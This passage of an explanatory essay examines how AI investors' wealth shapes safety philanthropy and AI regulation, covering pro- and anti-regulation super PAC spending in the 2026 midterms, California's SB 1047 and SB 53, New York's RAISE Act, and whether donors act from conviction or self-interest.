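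The usual reply is that a crash would more likely mean AI had disappointed investors, in which case safety work would be less urgent. Both kinds of crash are possible, but according to the post, the technical evidence makes disappointment unlikely. Some accidents might also leave the leading labs richer, if governments paid them to fix the problem.

Whatever the cause, a fall would hit many safety groups at once because their donors own similar shares. Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022. The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge rose from $112 billion at the offer price to about $162 billion by December 4, when the shares were up about 45% at around $120, according to Fortune. Donors can reduce the risk from a fall by selling gradually and promising grants for two years at a time. Anthropic's rules for staff may help, since employees must set most of their sales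 in advance and can't keep those shares whenever they feel optimistic.

Turning AI shares into grants for safety work takes time. Tallinn concedes that his policy works badly if advanced AI arrives very soon. The founders can't sell most of their shares until November 2027, and if Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, AI may already match human researchers by then. Grantmaking adds more delay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took applications for its 2026 round until April and expected to announce results in September. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending charitable money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

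Donors with other assets can avoid some of the wait by spending those first and replacing them with AI gains later. Coefficient Giving seems to be doing something like this. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to arrive. But GiveWell works mainly in global health, so that money won't make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was nearing the rate of spending that would use up their fortune in their lifetimes, which limits how much more they can bring forward.

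## Investors' spending on AI legislation

Investors with strong views about AI can also spend money to try to change the laws that govern it, and American election rules make part of that spending public. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a nonprofit that campaigns on policy usually doesn't have to name its donors. Both sides of the argument over AI regulation use both kinds of organisation.

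### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the group's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI ..." or delay AI's benefits. Marc Andreessen made much the same case in his essays.

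Nearly all of the money raised by the committee Leading the Future came from four people. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, a political news site. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists another $25 million from an Andreessen Horowitz company in the first quarter of 2026, half in each founder's name. By October 14, the committee had raised $75.98 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). The four donors had supplied about 99% of that total, and Andreessen and Horowitz about two-thirds.

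Leading the Future has claimed larger sums, saying in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total seems to have included pledges, at least one of which fell through.

The committee passes most of its money to affiliates, mainly American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. These transfers made up $47 million of the $52 million it had paid out by mid-October, so adding its spending to its affiliates' counts the same dollars twice. The affiliates' purchases are also hard to trace. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, alleged in an FEC complaint that the affiliates had hidden payments behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

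Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, including races in Texas, Illinois, North Carolina and Georgia. It planned to run advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if they never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Votes for its candidates are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

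### The committees that want stricter rules

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. They say they want more openness from AI companies, closer monitoring of risks and protection for the public. Public First also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

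Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that the money not be used to influence elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because money for policy work can free other donors' money for advertisements. Anthropic's shareholders bear the cost of these gifts whether or not they favour regulation. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of FEC records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

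Many of Public First's other donors are anonymous, so the public record is much more complete about who paid to resist AI regulation than about who paid to promote it. It also can't show how many investors gave to Public First.

A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. It spent more than $1 million against two candidates, a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

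### What the money won

The two main networks' results in the 2026 elections look very different. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, whose figure for Public First's spending was supplied by the group itself.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
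| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected to Congress | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the FEC-based total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. This is lower than the networks' own totals, which probably include spending that the FEC-based count leaves out, such as money for state races.

Leading the Future's 85% success rate mostly reflects the races it chose, since many of its candidates were in safe seats. Race choice also affected the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI committees. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

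The biggest contest was June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and promised on election night not to take his cues from either side, so the result did not clearly give Leading the Future an ally.

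The networks also opposed each other in Florida's 25th district, where Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer and Think Big spent about $260,000 on the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who won. In both races, the side that spent less got the result it wanted. Two races are too few to show that the money had no effect, but they are a reason not to assume that it decided the others.

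A primary in Montana shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of this spending. Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a super PAC in Leading the Future's network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent, Aaron Flint. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). But Flint also had Donald Trump's endorsement, and in November Flint lost the seat to a Democrat.

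The New York primary may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the pro-industry spending. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the venture capitalist who had funded Think Big, said in October that he would not give again. Leading the Future then spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

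American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She lost by more than four points in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, though Democrats did well across the country that night.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a determined minority could be enough to block one.

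### California's SB 1047

Venture firms were fighting AI bills before these committees existed. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and required an enormous amount of computing to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if their carelessness led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

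Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator organised a letter of protest from startup founders. They feared that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download if they might be liable for how other people used them. They wanted the law to punish harmful uses of AI instead.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024. The main changes have different origins:

| Change | Who had asked for it |
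|---|---|
| No new state agency for frontier models | Anthropic, among others |
| Less power for the attorney general to sue before any harm occurs | Anthropic, among others |
| Protection for people who spend less than $10 million adapting another developer's model | Startups, venture firms and supporters of open models |

Wiener said openly that the amendments responded to Anthropic's concerns, so Anthropic's influence on them is fairly clear. The third change addressed a complaint from investors, but Meta and some academics had made the same complaint. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the amended bill, while Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

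The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on how risky their uses were. His objection resembles the venture firms' argument, which is some evidence that they influenced him. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, and any of them might have been enough to persuade him.

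A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener also wrote. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not make them liable for disasters, as SB 1047 would have. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026 with Public First's support.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December in return for changes, which became law on March 27, 2026. The business news site The Paypers describes the version that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the table compares it with the bill the legislature first passed.

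| | Passed in June 2025 | In effect from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
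| Largest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

Of these provisions, only the ban on unsafe releases could have directly stopped a lab from deploying a dangerous model. Removing it mattered more than reducing the fines, since even $10 million is trivial to a company that earns billions.

Andreessen Horowitz backed the American Innovators Network, which planned to spend "north of six figures" opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Hochul's changes went in the direction the network wanted, but her version closely followed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, so she may simply have wanted New York's rules to match California's. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a group worked on but not the edits it requested, so nobody can trace the dropped ban to a particular investor.

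Leading the Future spent its millions too late to explain most of this. It launched after the legislature had passed the bill and spent heavily against Bores only after Hochul had signed it. Its spending could still discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills, which would show up mainly as fewer bills being introduced.

### Conviction or self-interest?

A donation is better evidence of belief than an essay, because an essay costs almost nothing and can help a firm attract founders. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million to Leading the Future and got no shares in return. But the gift could also protect the shares their firm already owns.

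If the firm's funds held $20 billion of AI shares and its partners kept a fifth of any gains, a law that lowered the value of those shares by 1.25% would cost the partners $50 million, as much as they donated. The $20 billion is an invented figure, but the firm manages over $100 billion in total. If the donations had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the law, it would have to lower the shares' value by 12.5% for the partners to break even.

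A strict law that delayed new models might do that much damage, but a requirement to publish a safety plan almost certainly would not. If self-interest alone explains the donations, the investors must expect much harsher laws than the RAISE Act, or expect the committee to win them other favours. Otherwise, they are probably also donating to advance their view that AI should develop quickly.

Andreessen Horowitz's other political donations suggest self-interest. By May 2026, the firm had given at least $115.5 million to political groups this election cycle, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, which cites a New York Times analysis. Of that, $47.5 million went to the cryptocurrency group Fairshake, nearly as much as the firm's founders gave to Leading the Future. The firm invests heavily in cryptocurrency, where the danger of runaway AI is irrelevant,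 so both gifts could be explained by a general wish to keep regulators away from its investments or by a sincere belief that regulation holds back technology.

Anthropic's motives are also mixed. Andreessen thinks AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors, but the RAISE Act exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, a group that includes most startups but not Anthropic. However, Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so complying with such rules costs it little and may be more expensive for less careful rivals. Supporting stricter rules also strengthens the reputation for safety that it markets to customers.

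Donations would be stronger evidence of investors' beliefs if they supported laws that would hurt the investors' own portfolios. A venture capitalist who owned shares in several labs and funded a campaign for a binding limit on AI development would be hard to accuse of self-interest. Public First's anonymous donors may include such people, but the FEC records can't show whether they do.
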